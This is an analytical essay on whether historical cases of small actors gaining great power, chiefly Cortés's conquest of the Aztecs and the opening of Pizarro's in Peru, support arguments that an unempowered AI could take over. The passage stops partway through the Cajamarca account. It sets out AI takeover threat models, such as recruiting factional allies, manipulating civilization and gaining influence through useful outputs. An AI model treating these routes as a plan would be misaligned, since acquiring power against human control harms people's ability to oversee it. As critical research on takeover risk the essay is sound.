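# Small actors who gained great power from weak starting positions, as precedents for AI takeover

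## The argument from history and the question it is meant to answer

In an AI takeover, an AI system suddenly or gradually gains control over human affairs that people cannot take back. Some writers who take this possibility seriously think an AI could become dangerous in this way only after people had given it substantial power, such as control of a budget, a weapons system or a company. Others think a capable enough AI could start without any such power and acquire it. People who hold the second view often appeal to history. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Adolf Hitler joined a tiny party in Munich in 1919 and was dictator of Germany by the mid-1930s. Other cases include founders of religions, impostors and gang leaders in prison.

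An *unempowered AI* is a capable AI to which nobody has given money, legal standing, command over people or control of important systems. *Granted authority* is power given to an actor by someone entitled to give it, such as a general's command or a chief executive's right to sign contracts. *Seizure* is gaining power that nobody entitled to give it meant to give. One career can include both, as when a president gives a general command of an army and the general turns it on the president to seize further power. For many famous conquerors, it is hard to say how much of their power came from each source.

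### Whether power has to be given

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than today's, but people and organizations still hold most of the control, and a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI. They base this picture on splitting "intelligence" into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). For example, an AI might draft a better national budget than any finance ministry, but that ability alone would not give it a vote on the budget.

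Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated part of the case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI will transform society but expect the pace to depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in capabilities. They call the opposing view technological determinism, meaning the view that a superintelligence would transform society by itself and sweep away human and organizational bottlenecks. They write about the speed of change rather than takeover, but some of the same obstacles apply to both. An AI without authority needs people to sign documents, make payments or follow its instructions, and institutions can be slow to do all of these.

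The other side starts from relative strength. According to AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us*, a weak AI might obey people and one of roughly human power might trade with them, but a sufficiently capable one might try to take control. It supports this with a comparison to chimpanzees, which are physically stronger than humans but would still lose any conflict with them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to this sort of inference in his review of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI far more capable than humans. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, quoted the review in *Superintelligence 8*. Davis pointed out that a much larger growth in brain size, before humans appeared, had brought no comparable jump in power. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse.

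Historical cases avoid part of Davis's objection. Cortés and the Aztec ruler Moctezuma were both human, and any gap in skill between them was narrow. If gaps that narrow have decided whether empires survived, nobody needs to work out what a gap as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees would do.

Some arguments for takeover from a weak start don't depend on this history. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with only human-level ability and no bodies could win by quickly coming to rival humanity in numbers and resources. An AI population of that size would no longer be a small actor, so the example of Cortés has little relevance to it.

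### The premises

The *precedent argument* is the inference that because weak human actors have gained great power, a capable AI could too. People who use it rarely write out the steps. Written out, they are:

1. Weak humans have gained great power.
2. They did it mainly by skill at persuasion, planning or technology.
3. An AI could match or exceed that skill.
4. Nothing else they relied on would be missing for an AI.

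If all four hold, an unempowered AI could gain great power.

The first premise is fairly safe, though "weak" has to be applied carefully, since a man with few soldiers may have a king's support. The third premise is about AI systems, so history can't settle it. Someone can accept both the first and third premises and still reject the argument.

The dispute is mainly about premises 2 and 4. Premise 2 is a claim about causes. Cortés had steel, horses and a talent for negotiation, but he also had many thousands of native allies, and a smallpox epidemic struck his enemies in the middle of the war. Historians disagree about how much of the result to credit to skill. Premise 4 is about whatever skill does not explain.

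A defender of premise 2 can save it by broadening "skill" to include finding allies and choosing when to act, but this makes premise 4 harder to defend. The allies had to exist and be willing to deal with the newcomer, who in every historical case was a human able to swear an oath, marry into a local family and hold land.

Even a sound version of the argument shows only that an AI could take over. A successful conquest from a weak start is an *existence proof*, a case showing that something can happen but not how often. Estimating a probability requires a *base rate*, the share of comparable attempts that succeed, which means counting the failures too. Few people write books about failed expeditions, so successes are better remembered than failures, a distortion called a *selection effect*.

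At Daniel Kokotajlo's June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, an audience member asked whether any would-be conquistadors had failed. Kokotajlo, a researcher who has done much to develop the historical argument, guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. He did not know the full answer for the rest of the world. The count matters because three successes would be a rate of one in four if there were twelve attempts, but one in a hundred if there were three hundred.

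A low success rate is less comforting if there are many attempts. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. But real attempts would not be independent, because an early failure might put everyone on guard or teach the next actor what to avoid.

The existence proof also covers only partial takeovers. PauseAI's *AI takeover*, a campaign page that expects a superintelligent AI's takeover attempt to succeed, concedes that no single person has ever controlled the entire world. The people in these cases took countries and empires while other powers remained independent, so a takeover of the whole world is an extrapolation from them.

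### Who has used the argument

The argument grew out of *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, which Grace published in 2014 on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced AI. She wrote that any takeover story needs a mechanism by which a program on a computer gains control of large physical resources. She asked for mechanisms that would be plausible with the technology ordinary scientists expected within fifteen years. Most replies were about computer security, money and weapons, and they contained little history.

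One commenter replied that being granted authority differs from seizing power, and asked whether an AI that became a company's chief executive would control the company or only be free to do what people expect of chief executives. The commenter thought it could negotiate a merger but could not hire scientists and tell them to mass-produce nerve gas. Another participant answered that the head of a company like Google could buy up robot manufacturers without explaining why, and that outsiders would invent explanations themselves. Both have a point, because an office gives its holder a great deal of power for purposes that look normal and much less for any other.

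Historical examples entered the discussion that October, when the reading group reached Bostrom's idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for complete world domination. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, a participant named JoshuaFox cited the Spanish in America, arguing that a few hundred men had conquered a large empire and that this was not luck, since both Cortés and Francisco Pizarro had done it. Another participant, SteveG, replied that the Spaniards had killed or captured the opposing leaders and had brought diseases to which they were immune. A third said the Spaniards had fought with far more than a few hundred men, because many local rebels had joined them.

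About five years later, Kokotajlo replied in the same thread that the Spaniards did have help from rebels and malcontents, and that an AI would too. Its takeover, he wrote, might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. He thus accepts the objection to premise 2, and his argument depends entirely on premise 4. He may be right, but the conquistadors' record cannot show that he is, because the rebels of 1519 were deciding whether to join other humans, not an AI.

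In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used different cases to answer the question of how a superintelligent AI could do harm if it was only one program on one computer. He replied that it could manipulate all of the human civilization around it, socially or technologically. His social example was Hitler, who used oratory and an understanding of people's prejudices to take over a continent. His technological example was Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. He called each a lower bound on how bad a superintelligence with the same kind of skill could be.

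The term "lower bound" is too strong. It would be correct if results depended on skill alone, because anyone more skilled than Hitler would then do at least as well. If results also depend on circumstances, Hitler is one of thousands of speakers, picked out afterwards because his result was so extreme. An equally gifted speaker in a calmer country might have risen no higher than a town council.

Alexander also asked whether careful researchers could withhold even this much power by keeping the AI in a sealed cave, with no internet connection and only trained staff to talk to. He answered that the AI might then be safe but would certainly be useless. Once people ask it for a cancer drug and manufacture what it describes, it affects millions of bodies. This is a good reason to doubt that any AI worth building would stay completely powerless for long, but a weaker reason to expect it to seize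 power, since the people making the drug can test it first.

In 2020, Kokotajlo explained that the history was meant to counter a simple model in which an AI starts in a laboratory with very few resources, and so needs godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. Bostrom's list of AI "superpowers" sets a similar bar, since it counts hacking or persuasion only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilization can muster. Kokotajlo replied that conquerors gain allies a step at a time and never face the whole world at once. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the essay behind the talk, added a third conquest, by the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. Kokotajlo claimed only that a small force with moderately better technology and cunning can occasionally conquer large regions, and he said outright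 that the cases prove nothing about AI. Grace (2018) was similarly measured, and thought that someone could take over the world without a sudden jump in technology, but that this was less likely than a takeover with one.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay written with extensive help from AI, is the newest and most sweeping version of the argument. It collects historical parallels for thirteen risks of superintelligence, starting with takeover. Its takeover cases include Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the Normans, the Bolsheviks and the East India Company, along with Otto von Bismarck and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him. The list's range is useful, but it mixes two kinds of case. Bismarck was the Prussian king's chief minister, and Altman had been running the company. Their cases show how hard it is to remove someone who already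 holds granted authority, and are no evidence about an actor who starts without it. The essay also assumes premise 2 in its treatment of Pizarro. It mentions a civil war and a population weakened by disease, but then draws a lesson about what a small, "cognitively superior" system can do.

### The Nakamoto example

Of these cases, Nakamoto's is the closest to an AI's situation. In 2008 someone using that name posted a design for a digital currency to a mailing list for cryptographers. Alexander describes a person who had no resources except the ability to make one post to an internet forum, and who turned it into a fortune of billions. AISafety.info uses the same case and adds that nothing in the process required Nakamoto to be human. This is a fair point, since nobody on the list needed to see Nakamoto or verify who they were.

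However, the single post contributed less to this outcome than what came before and after it. The mailing list already existed, and its readers had been thinking about digital cash for years. Nakamoto then released working software and spent about two years improving it and answering questions. Volunteers ran the program, found its faults and eventually took over its development. The coins had almost no market price until other people set up exchanges that sold them for ordinary money. Alexander also gets the order of events wrong. Nakamoto built up the hoard after the software was public, when few others were running it.

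Nakamoto appears never to have spent the fortune, usually estimated at around a million bitcoins, apart from a few small early transfers. The example therefore supports the claim that an anonymous actor can acquire great wealth on paper through skill and other people's cooperation. Nakamoto never tested whether someone could use that wealth to command people while staying anonymous.

### Four questions for every case

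The same four questions can separate skill from everything else in each of the historical cases.

**What did the actor start with?** Starting assets include soldiers and money, as well as less visible ones such as citizenship, military training or a famous name. If the actor turns out to have been strong from the beginning, the case does not support premise 1.

**Whose authority did it borrow?** Some actors work through a *host institution*, a functioning organization or office whose authority, staff or trust they can use. Others have a *patron*, a stronger party that licenses, funds or shelters them. An AI may find it hard to get either, so this question is a test of premise 4.

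**Which division did the actor exploit?** Civil wars, resentful subjects and rival elites provide *local allies*, groups inside the target society that join the actor for their own reasons. The more these allies would have fought anyway, the less the actor's skill explains the outcome.

In some cases, a governor, judge or emperor could have stopped the small actor's rise but misjudged the danger or chose not to act. In others, by the time anyone saw the danger, nobody was still strong enough to stop it.

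## Hernán Cortés and the fall of the Aztec Empire, 1519–1521

In 1519 the Aztec Empire covered most of central Mexico. Three allied city-states controlled it, and the strongest was Tenochtitlan, built on a lake island where Mexico City stands today. The Aztecs seldom governed the places they conquered. According to a 2007 *Military History* article republished by HistoryNet, they left local kings in power as long as tribute kept coming, because garrisons would have tied up their army. As a result, many subject cities still had their own rulers and soldiers.

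Cortés left Cuba in February 1519, and Tenochtitlan surrendered on 13 August 1521. In between, he nearly lost everything three times, and each time he survived because people with more soldiers than he had either spared him or changed sides.

### From Cuba to Tlaxcala

Cortés came from the minor nobility. He studied for two years at Salamanca, then went to the Caribbean, where he worked as a notary and acquired land. In 1518 the governor of Cuba, Diego Velázquez, appointed him to lead an expedition to the mainland, which Cortés partly paid for himself. Velázquez changed his mind early in 1519 and Cortés sailed anyway, according to the encyclopedia chapter *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)*. The historian Matthew Restall puts the number of men at 450. Restall has written two books against the traditional story of the conquest, and in a hostile review of the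 Spanish edition of one, *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*, Bernard Grunberg (2022) corrects his figure to almost 600.

Cortés could have been executed for defying a governor, so he founded a town, Veracruz, and appointed a council for it, which elected him chief justice and captain. On paper, he now answered directly to the king. He sent representatives to Spain on one ship to argue his case and scuttled the other ships so that his men could not go home.

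After Cortés defeated a Maya army in Tabasco, the Maya gave him twenty enslaved women. One of them, Malintzin, also known as La Malinche or Doña Marina, became his interpreter. She came from a high-ranking family that spoke Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, and had learned Maya while enslaved. One of the Spaniards, Jerónimo de Aguilar, had learned Maya after a shipwreck in 1511. At first Malintzin translated Nahuatl into Maya and Aguilar translated the Maya into Spanish, but she eventually learned enough Spanish to translate without him.

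She also gathered intelligence and persuaded towns to feed the Spaniards. Cortés promised her "more than her liberty" in return, then played down her role in his letters to the king. For months he depended on her for every negotiation with a Nahuatl speaker, and nobody recorded which words were his and which were hers, so it is hard to say how much of the diplomacy usually credited to Cortés was his.

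Cortés's first allies were the Totonacs, a coastal people who resented paying tribute to the Aztecs. In August 1519 he marched inland with about 300 Spaniards, 17 horses, 50 Totonac warriors and 200 porters. The route led through Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces that had stayed independent of the empire. At the border his horsemen chased a small party of armed men, who drew the Spaniards into an ambush by about 3,000 soldiers.

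After several more days of attacks, about 50 of the 300 Spaniards were dead and most of the others were wounded. The HistoryNet article estimates that the porters could have carried only enough ammunition for seven to twelve hours of hard fighting. The Tlaxcalans could have won without attacking again, by surrounding the Spaniards and waiting for them to starve. Instead they offered an alliance, and on 23 September Cortés entered Tlaxcala as a guest.

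### Why Tlaxcala and other states joined

Ross Hassig's *Xicotencatl* traces the decision to a rivalry between two of the four provinces. Xicotencatl the Younger, heir to one of them, commanded the army and wanted to keep fighting. Maxixcatl, king of the other, would have lost influence if Xicotencatl had won. The council of kings ordered a halt, Xicotencatl ignored it, and the troops from Maxixcatl's province went home, which left Xicotencatl with too few men to be sure of victory. The quarrel probably saved Cortés's life, though he knew little or nothing about it.

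Tlaxcala also had a strategic reason to ally with the Spanish. The Aztecs had fought it for nearly sixty years and had conquered or won over its neighbours one by one, so it was perhaps no more than two decades from defeat. Armies in central Mexico usually won battles by breaking the enemy's line, which was very difficult when both sides had the same weapons. The Spanish could do it with guns, crossbows and horses. They were too few to exploit the gap, but Tlaxcala had tens of thousands of soldiers who could.

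The historian Camilla Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, puts more weight on fear. Cortés wrote that he burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages, one with over three thousand houses, and that the Tlaxcalans would rather become the king's vassals than see their families killed. He had an interest in presenting allies as subjects who had submitted, but the violence was real. The archaeologist David Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, describes a sixteenth-century map by the Otomi, a people on Tlaxcala's northern border, that shows Spanish horsemen beheading local people. The Tlaxcalans' own illustrated history shows them giving Cortés turkeys in the same place, because by then they were asking the Spanish king for privileges and wanted to look as if they had always been loyal.

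Other states had similar motives. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk about the conquistadors cited Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* for the point that Mexico's peoples were often hostile to one another and looked for allies against whichever local power was strongest. Some towns joined under pressure. In a letter to the king, excerpted in the American Historical Association's *Cortes Gains More Indian Allies*, Cortés wrote that several lakeside towns joined him during the siege partly because his existing allies were raiding them.

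The first joint operation by the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans was at Cholula, a city that had recently left Tlaxcala's side for the Aztecs'. Cortés massacred its nobles in October 1519. Spanish accounts say he did so to prevent an ambush that Malintzin had warned him about. Hassig finds no evidence of a hidden Aztec army and thinks the Tlaxcalans steered Cortés there, since Cholula was not on the way to Tenochtitlan. For the Tlaxcalans, the massacre removed a nearby enemy and tested whether the Spaniards could be trusted to fight the empire. This explanation is inferred from who benefited, but it accounts for the detour better than the Spanish version does.

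### Moctezuma and the army from Cuba

The Aztec emperor Moctezuma received the Spaniards and many hundreds of Tlaxcalans in his capital in November 1519. Cortés later told the Spanish king that he took Moctezuma prisoner about a week after arriving and ruled the empire through him for months. AI Impacts repeats this version in its essay on the conquistadors. This part of the story looks the most like a tiny group gaining an empire through nerve and cunning alone.

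Cortés probably arrested Moctezuma months later than he claimed. Townsend notes that about five hundred Spaniards were living in a city of perhaps a quarter of a million people and relied on their hosts for every meal. For five months Cortés told nobody outside Mexico of his supposed triumph, although he had men who could build ships. One of his captains recalled that nobody went a musket-shot from their quarters without permission. Townsend dates the arrest to about April 1520. Restall rejects the imprisonment entirely, and Grunberg objects that many witnesses testified to it. Townsend's date fits the evidence best because it accounts for both the testimony and the months of silence. If she is right, Cortés was a guest for most of the time he claimed to be ruling.

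In April, Velázquez's army, about twice the size of Cortés's, arrived under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés left a small garrison in the capital, marched to the coast, defeated Narváez in a surprise attack and took over most of his men. Townsend thinks holding Moctezuma made this possible, since Cortés could tell the newcomers that he already controlled a rich kingdom and offer them a share.

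Meanwhile Pedro de Alvarado, whom Cortés had left in charge of the garrison, massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city revolted. Cortés got back in but was then besieged. Moctezuma was killed, either by stones thrown from the crowd or by the Spaniards. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fled along the causeways. Townsend estimates that 400 to 600 Spaniards died, and Hassig more than 865. Both estimate that at least a thousand Tlaxcalans also died.

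### Recovery, smallpox and siege

The survivors reached Tlaxcala on 8 July. According to Memórica's *De Tlaxcala a Xochimilco*, a Mexican government history, Cortés's men urged him to retreat to the coast because they feared that the Tlaxcalans would turn on them while they were weak. Xicotencatl did argue for ending the alliance. The kings overruled him but demanded more in return for their support, including lordship over Cholula and two other cities.

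AI Impacts dates Cortés's first alliance with Tlaxcala to this point, but the alliance was already more than nine months old. The order matters for the precedent argument because the Spaniards had never been in Tenochtitlan without a powerful ally a few days' march away, and that ally took them in after their defeat.

The same essay describes the Spaniards as cut off from resupply. Spain sent no royal army, but ships kept arriving. By Townsend's count, seven came in mid-1520 with men and supplies, and three more early in 1521. Cortés also sent out treasure to buy horses and weapons.

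Narváez's expedition had brought smallpox, and by the autumn of 1520 an epidemic was raging in Tenochtitlan and spreading through central Mexico. It killed Cuitlahuac, Moctezuma's successor, and the Aztecs then chose Cuauhtemoc, their third emperor within a year. It also killed Maxixcatl, Cortés's main supporter in Tlaxcala. Townsend doubts that disease decided the war, since it weakened both sides. But a city under siege suffers more from an epidemic than the army outside. In a passage included in the American Historical Association's *Cortes Begs Mexicas to Surrender*, Cortés estimated that more than 50,000 people in Tenochtitlan died from drinking salt water, hunger or pestilence, but he did not say how many died of each.

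Cortés then gained a lakeshore base at Tetzcoco, one of the three cities that ran the empire, because its throne was disputed. Its king, Coanacoch, stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan, but a rival, Ixtlilxochitl, sided with Cortés and brought him troops and food. Tlaxcalans cut the timber for thirteen small warships and carried it overland in pieces so that the attackers could control the lake.

The siege began in late May 1521 and nearly failed a month later. On 30 June the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and sacrificed them within sight of the others. Tens of thousands of allied soldiers went home, then came back in July. Historians disagree about why they returned. A common explanation is that Aztec priests had promised victory within eight days and were wrong. Townsend notes that Cortés reported a new ship with powder and crossbows just before the allies returned. Restall (2021), in *The three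 greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, connects their return to the defenders' retreat into the last district of the city. In each account, the allies were judging for themselves which side was likely to win.

### What share of the army came from Cuba

On 28 April 1521 Cortés counted his Spanish troops at Tetzcoco and reported 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and just over 700 foot soldiers. *El alarde cortesiano* (Ríos Saloma 2021) compares this count with a higher figure from the soldier and chronicler Bernal Díaz and arrives at a plausible range of 950 to 1,050 Spanish troops. It cites specialists' estimates of 50,000 to 90,000 indigenous allies in the first days of the siege and up to 150,000 in June and July.

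| Date | Spaniards with Cortés | Indigenous allies |
|---|---|---|
| February 1519, leaving Cuba | 450 to almost 600 | none |
| August 1519, marching inland | about 300 | about 50 warriors and 200 porters |
| November 1519, entering Tenochtitlan | about 250 to 500 | many hundreds |
| May 1521, start of the siege | 950 to 1,050 | 50,000 to 90,000 |
| June and July 1521 | about 1,000 | up to 150,000 |

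If 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside 50,000 allies, they made up about 2 percent of the army. Their share falls to 1.1 percent with 90,000 allies and to about 0.7 percent with 150,000. Restall puts it at less than 1 percent, while Kokotajlo's figure of 98 percent native allies matches the low end of the estimates of allied numbers in the first days.

These percentages include Narváez's men, who had also come from Cuba, and later arrivals from elsewhere. The company that sailed with Cortés made up an even smaller share. Grunberg says that more than a third of its 600 men, or at least 200, lived beyond 1521. If between 200 and 600 of them were at the siege, they made up between one in 750 and one in 250 of the army at its largest.

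The allied figures are rough. In a letter excerpted in the American Historical Association's *Cortes Tries to Take Tenochtitlan*, Cortés claimed more than 150,000 warriors in a single day's fighting. Modern estimates may partly depend on his word, and Grunberg warns that sixteenth-century writers did not aim at exact numbers. But even if there were only 20,000 allies, about one soldier in twenty would have been Spanish. Between the march inland and the siege, the Spanish force roughly tripled while the allied force grew about a thousandfold.

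### What historians have revised

The story many people still learn, that the Aztecs took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl returning from the east as prophesied, first appears in full in the 1560s. It is in the Florentine Codex, which a Spanish friar compiled with young men from the old Aztec elite. Their fathers and grandfathers had failed to foresee the invasion, and a prophecy that had paralysed everyone was a convenient excuse for that failure. Townsend traces the broader claim that the Mexicans saw the Spaniards as gods to a 1552 history by Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's former secretary, who never visited the Americas. Cortés did not make the claim himself. Some people did call the Spaniards *teotl*, but the word could mean a god, a demon or a person who impersonated a god in ceremonies.

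Grunberg defends part of the older view, arguing that indigenous sources confirm the myth and that belief in the Spaniards' divinity made the Aztecs less willing to fight at first. However, he does not answer Townsend's point that these sources date from decades after the war. Moctezuma's actions at the time also look practical. He had the coast watched from 1517 and sent painters to record the number of men, horses and ships.

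The Aztecs gathered good intelligence on the Spaniards and judged the threat sensibly, but they still lost. This makes the case more troubling as a precedent than if they had lost because they mistook the Spaniards for gods, since it suggests that being well informed may not be enough to keep a society safe.

Historians have also revised their view of who fought the war. Restall's 2003 book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples, according to a review in Publishers Weekly. His *The three greatest myths* adds that most of the besiegers were former subjects of the Aztecs. His later book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, goes further and treats Cortés as what a HistoryNet review calls "a mediocre captain" who was lucky to survive that war. Grunberg replies that Cortés quickly saw how close to rebellion much of the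 empire was and built a policy of alliances on it. The dispute is hard to settle because, as Townsend notes, Cortés's letters are the only documents certainly written during the conquest by someone who was there, and he wrote them to justify a mutiny.

Townsend thinks the Spaniards would have starved or failed without indigenous help, but that their technology kept the allies with them. She therefore disagrees with both the traditional story and the view that allies alone explain the conquest. She counts ships, navigation and printing as well as steel and horses, and concludes that if Cortés had failed, some later expedition would have succeeded. Her later book *Fifth Sun* retells Aztec history from annals that Nahuatl speakers wrote after the conquest, according to Mexico News Daily's *Fifth Sun, a history of the Aztecs*.

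If Townsend is right about this, the case is weaker evidence about what small actors can do than it seems. Cortés's company was small, but it came from a society that could keep sending more ships, and the Aztecs had no way to strike back across the Atlantic. An AI acting alone would lack comparable support unless it could copy itself or recruit people who could supply it.

The third revision concerns the period after the city fell. Restall writes that about a thousand Spaniards were present at the surrender and were far from controlling Mexico. Campaigns in and around the former empire went on for another 26 years, still with more indigenous soldiers than Spanish ones. *La nobleza indígena de México ante la conquista española* (De Rojas, 2007) finds that native lords continued under Spanish rule. The participant in the discussion under Kokotajlo's talk adds that the Spaniards worked through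 these lords and took over the existing tribute and labour systems. So a coalition destroyed the capital within about two years of the Spanish landing, but gaining control of the country took decades.

### Whether Cortés used the Tlaxcalans

Until August 1521, the Tlaxcalans were arguably using Cortés at least as much as he was using them. They spared him when they could have killed him and may have chosen his first target. In the final battles, they sometimes dressed a few Spaniards as Indians and hid them in their own ranks so that the Aztecs would attack before seeing the guns. HistoryNet's article calls the conquest a Tlaxcalan victory that the Spaniards took credit for.

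Cortés could also exploit Tlaxcalan politics. Just before the siege he had Xicotencatl hanged for desertion. Hassig doubts the charge because Xicotencatl had supposedly marched with his army for three days and then left it the same night. A rival general from Maxixcatl's province, who stood to inherit his command, had reported him. The hanging rid Cortés of a possible opponent and gained the rival a promotion, and Tlaxcala's rulers accepted desertion as the explanation.

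The balance of power between the Spaniards and the Tlaxcalans changed after the victory. Carballo argues that they had understood their alliance differently. In central Mexico a dominant city took tribute and left its partners' politics and religion alone, so the Tlaxcalans could expect to come out of the war as a leading power, but Spain intended to govern directly. Tlaxcala kept a semi-autonomous status as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century, which was more than most Mexican states got. However, it had helped replace the Aztec Empire, which it had been able to hold off, with a Spanish empire that was too strong for it to resist.

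The Tlaxcalans understood the force in front of them very well, but they could not estimate how many more Spaniards would come. This seems to be the closest parallel to AI in the case. A faction might recruit a capable AI against its rivals based on what the AI can do that year, and misjudge what it will be able to do in ten years.

AI Impacts asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. It doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, so it concludes that the Spaniards also had superior cunning. But Tlaxcala already had a large army, good generals and knowledge of the country, and mainly lacked weapons that could break an Aztec line. With those weapons it might well have taken Tenochtitlan, though it could not have brought in the ships that later let Spain dominate its allies.

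### The four questions

Cortés started with several hundred armed men, ships, horses, guns and money of his own. He was weak compared with the Aztec Empire but much stronger than most individuals, so his starting position was less like that of an AI with no power than the phrase "a few hundred men" suggests. His legal knowledge also mattered. He had worked as a notary, and he used the town council his men set up at Veracruz to claim legal authority for the expedition and defend himself against a charge of mutiny.

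Cortés relied on authority borrowed from others. He raised his crew under Velázquez's commission, used the council to claim command of it, and told Moctezuma that he was an envoy of the Spanish king. The king did not become his patron until 1522, when he made Cortés governor. Depending on a patron also meant that he could lose power. Cortés returned from a campaign in Honduras in 1526 to find other men running Mexico, and when he asked to be viceroy, the king gave him land and titles instead.

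Cortés exploited old divisions. Tlaxcala had been fighting the Aztecs since before he was born, and rival claimants were quarreling over the throne of Tetzcoco. But these conflicts had not brought down Tenochtitlan by themselves, and Tlaxcala had been losing. The Spaniards changed the outcome, though it is uncertain how much of this was due to skill and how much to weapons that nobody else had.

Several people could have stopped Cortés. Velázquez tried, but too late, and the army he sent ended up reinforcing Cortés. Moctezuma could have met the Spaniards with a huge force outside the capital, and later generations called him a coward because he didn't. Townsend argues that even a victory would have cost so many lives, so close to home, that the subject cities would have seen weakness and rebelled. The Tlaxcalans had the best chances, in September 1519 and again in July 1520, when a few hundred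 exhausted and wounded Spaniards arrived at their border. Both times they discussed killing or abandoning the Spaniards, but the majority thought Cortés was more useful alive.

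## Francisco Pizarro and the Inca civil war, 1532–1572

The Inca Empire ran along the Andes from what is now southern Colombia to central Chile and had perhaps 12 to 16 million people. On 16 November 1532, Francisco Pizarro's force of 168 men captured its ruler, Atahualpa. Cortés had needed tens of thousands of Mexican soldiers to take Tenochtitlan eleven years earlier, but Pizarro had no allied army that day. The capture is therefore better evidence than anything in Mexico for premise 2, that weak actors won mainly by skill, though the forty years of war that followed are much weaker evidence.

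### Two failed voyages and a royal licence

Pizarro was a captain's illegitimate son and never learned to read. But by 1524 he was one of the leading settlers in Panama, with a house, a farm and Indians who worked for him, according to *Reports on the Discovery of Peru*, a collection of eyewitness accounts by Xeres, Astete and others. Francisco de Xeres, who wrote the longest account, was Pizarro's secretary. He was writing for the Spanish king and had good reason to flatter Pizarro.

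Pizarro first sailed south in November 1524 with 112 men. They ran out of food and lived on seaweed and bitter palm fruit, and people defending a coastal town wounded Pizarro seven times and left him for dead. His partner, Diego de Almagro, went to look for him with 70 more men and lost an eye in a fight at the same place. By the time the two met again, about 130 of their men had died. On their second expedition, hunger killed most of the men too. When the governor of Panama sent a ship for the survivors, all but sixteen went home (most chroniclers put the number who stayed at thirteen). Those few sailed on with Pizarro and found rich towns on the coast of Peru. If he had gone home with the others, his attempt would be one of the forgotten failures that must be counted when estimating how often such attempts succeed.

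Pizarro then went to Spain to seek support. On 26 July 1529 the queen licensed him to discover and conquer Peru. The licence made him governor and gave him a salary from which he had to maintain troops, according to PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*. Almagro received only a modest salary and the command of a fortress at Tumbes, a coastal town, as the encyclopedia article *Capitulation of Toledo of 1529* notes. The two men later went to war with each other.

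Pizarro had royal approval before he set out, whereas Cortés got it only after he had won. The queen had the right to put Pizarro in command of Spaniards but not to give away Peru, so he was granted his power over his own men but seized his power over the Incas.

### The epidemic and the civil war

The emperor Huayna Capac died around 1528, probably of smallpox that had spread from Spanish settlements ahead of the Spaniards. His chosen heir died about the same time. Historians dispute how much disease explains the European conquests in general, but in this case it probably set off a war of succession. One son, Huáscar, took the throne in Cusco, the capital. Another, Atahualpa, was in Quito with the main army, which supported him. They fought from about 1529 until 1532, when Atahualpa's generals captured Huáscar near Cusco.

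In January 1531, Pizarro sailed from Panama for the third time, with 180 men and 37 horses. He found Tumbes in ruins, and the inhabitants blamed an epidemic and a war with a nearby island. As he marched south, people on the losing side of the civil war told him about it. One chief said Atahualpa had killed 4,000 of the 5,000 people in the chief's district. The figure may be exaggerated, but Pizarro knew before he met Atahualpa that many of the emperor's subjects hated their ruler.

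### The capture at Cajamarca

Atahualpa and Pizarro each encouraged the other to meet. Atahualpa sent gifts and a message that he would receive the Spaniards in peace at Cajamarca, a town in the mountains. Pizarro answered by offering to help Atahualpa against his enemies. The road crossed a steep pass with an undefended stone fort where, Xeres thought, a few men could have held off a great army. Spanish chronicles report that Atahualpa meant to keep a few Spaniards with useful skills, including a weaponsmith and a barber, and kill the rest. If so, he had a reason to let them come deep into his territory.

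Atahualpa knew how few the Spaniards were. An Indian whom Pizarro had sent to the Inca camp reported that Atahualpa's people were not worried, since the Spaniards had only two cannon and their horses carried no weapons. A chief on the coast had also told Atahualpa that he had killed three Spaniards and a horse.

The Spaniards reached Cajamarca on 15 November and found it almost empty. Atahualpa was camped about a league away with an army that Xeres put at more than 30,000 men, though some modern estimates reach 80,000. Pizarro sent two captains, his brother Hernando and Hernando de Soto, to invite Atahualpa into town, and Atahualpa agreed to come the next day. Pizarro hid his horsemen and foot soldiers in the buildings around the walled square.

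Atahualpa arrived just before sunset, carried on a litter by nobles and accompanied by several thousand attendants. Most of his army stayed outside. Xeres claims that the attendants had slings and stones under their clothes, but he also writes that none of them raised a weapon against a Spaniard, so they had probably not come to fight.

A friar, Vicente de Valverde, walked out with a cross and a religious book and called on Atahualpa to accept Christianity. Atahualpa threw the book down and demanded the return of cloth taken from his storehouses. Titu Cusi, a nephew of Atahualpa who dictated an Inca account decades later, said instead that they quarreled because the Spaniards had insulted Atahualpa by ignoring a ceremonial drink he offered them.

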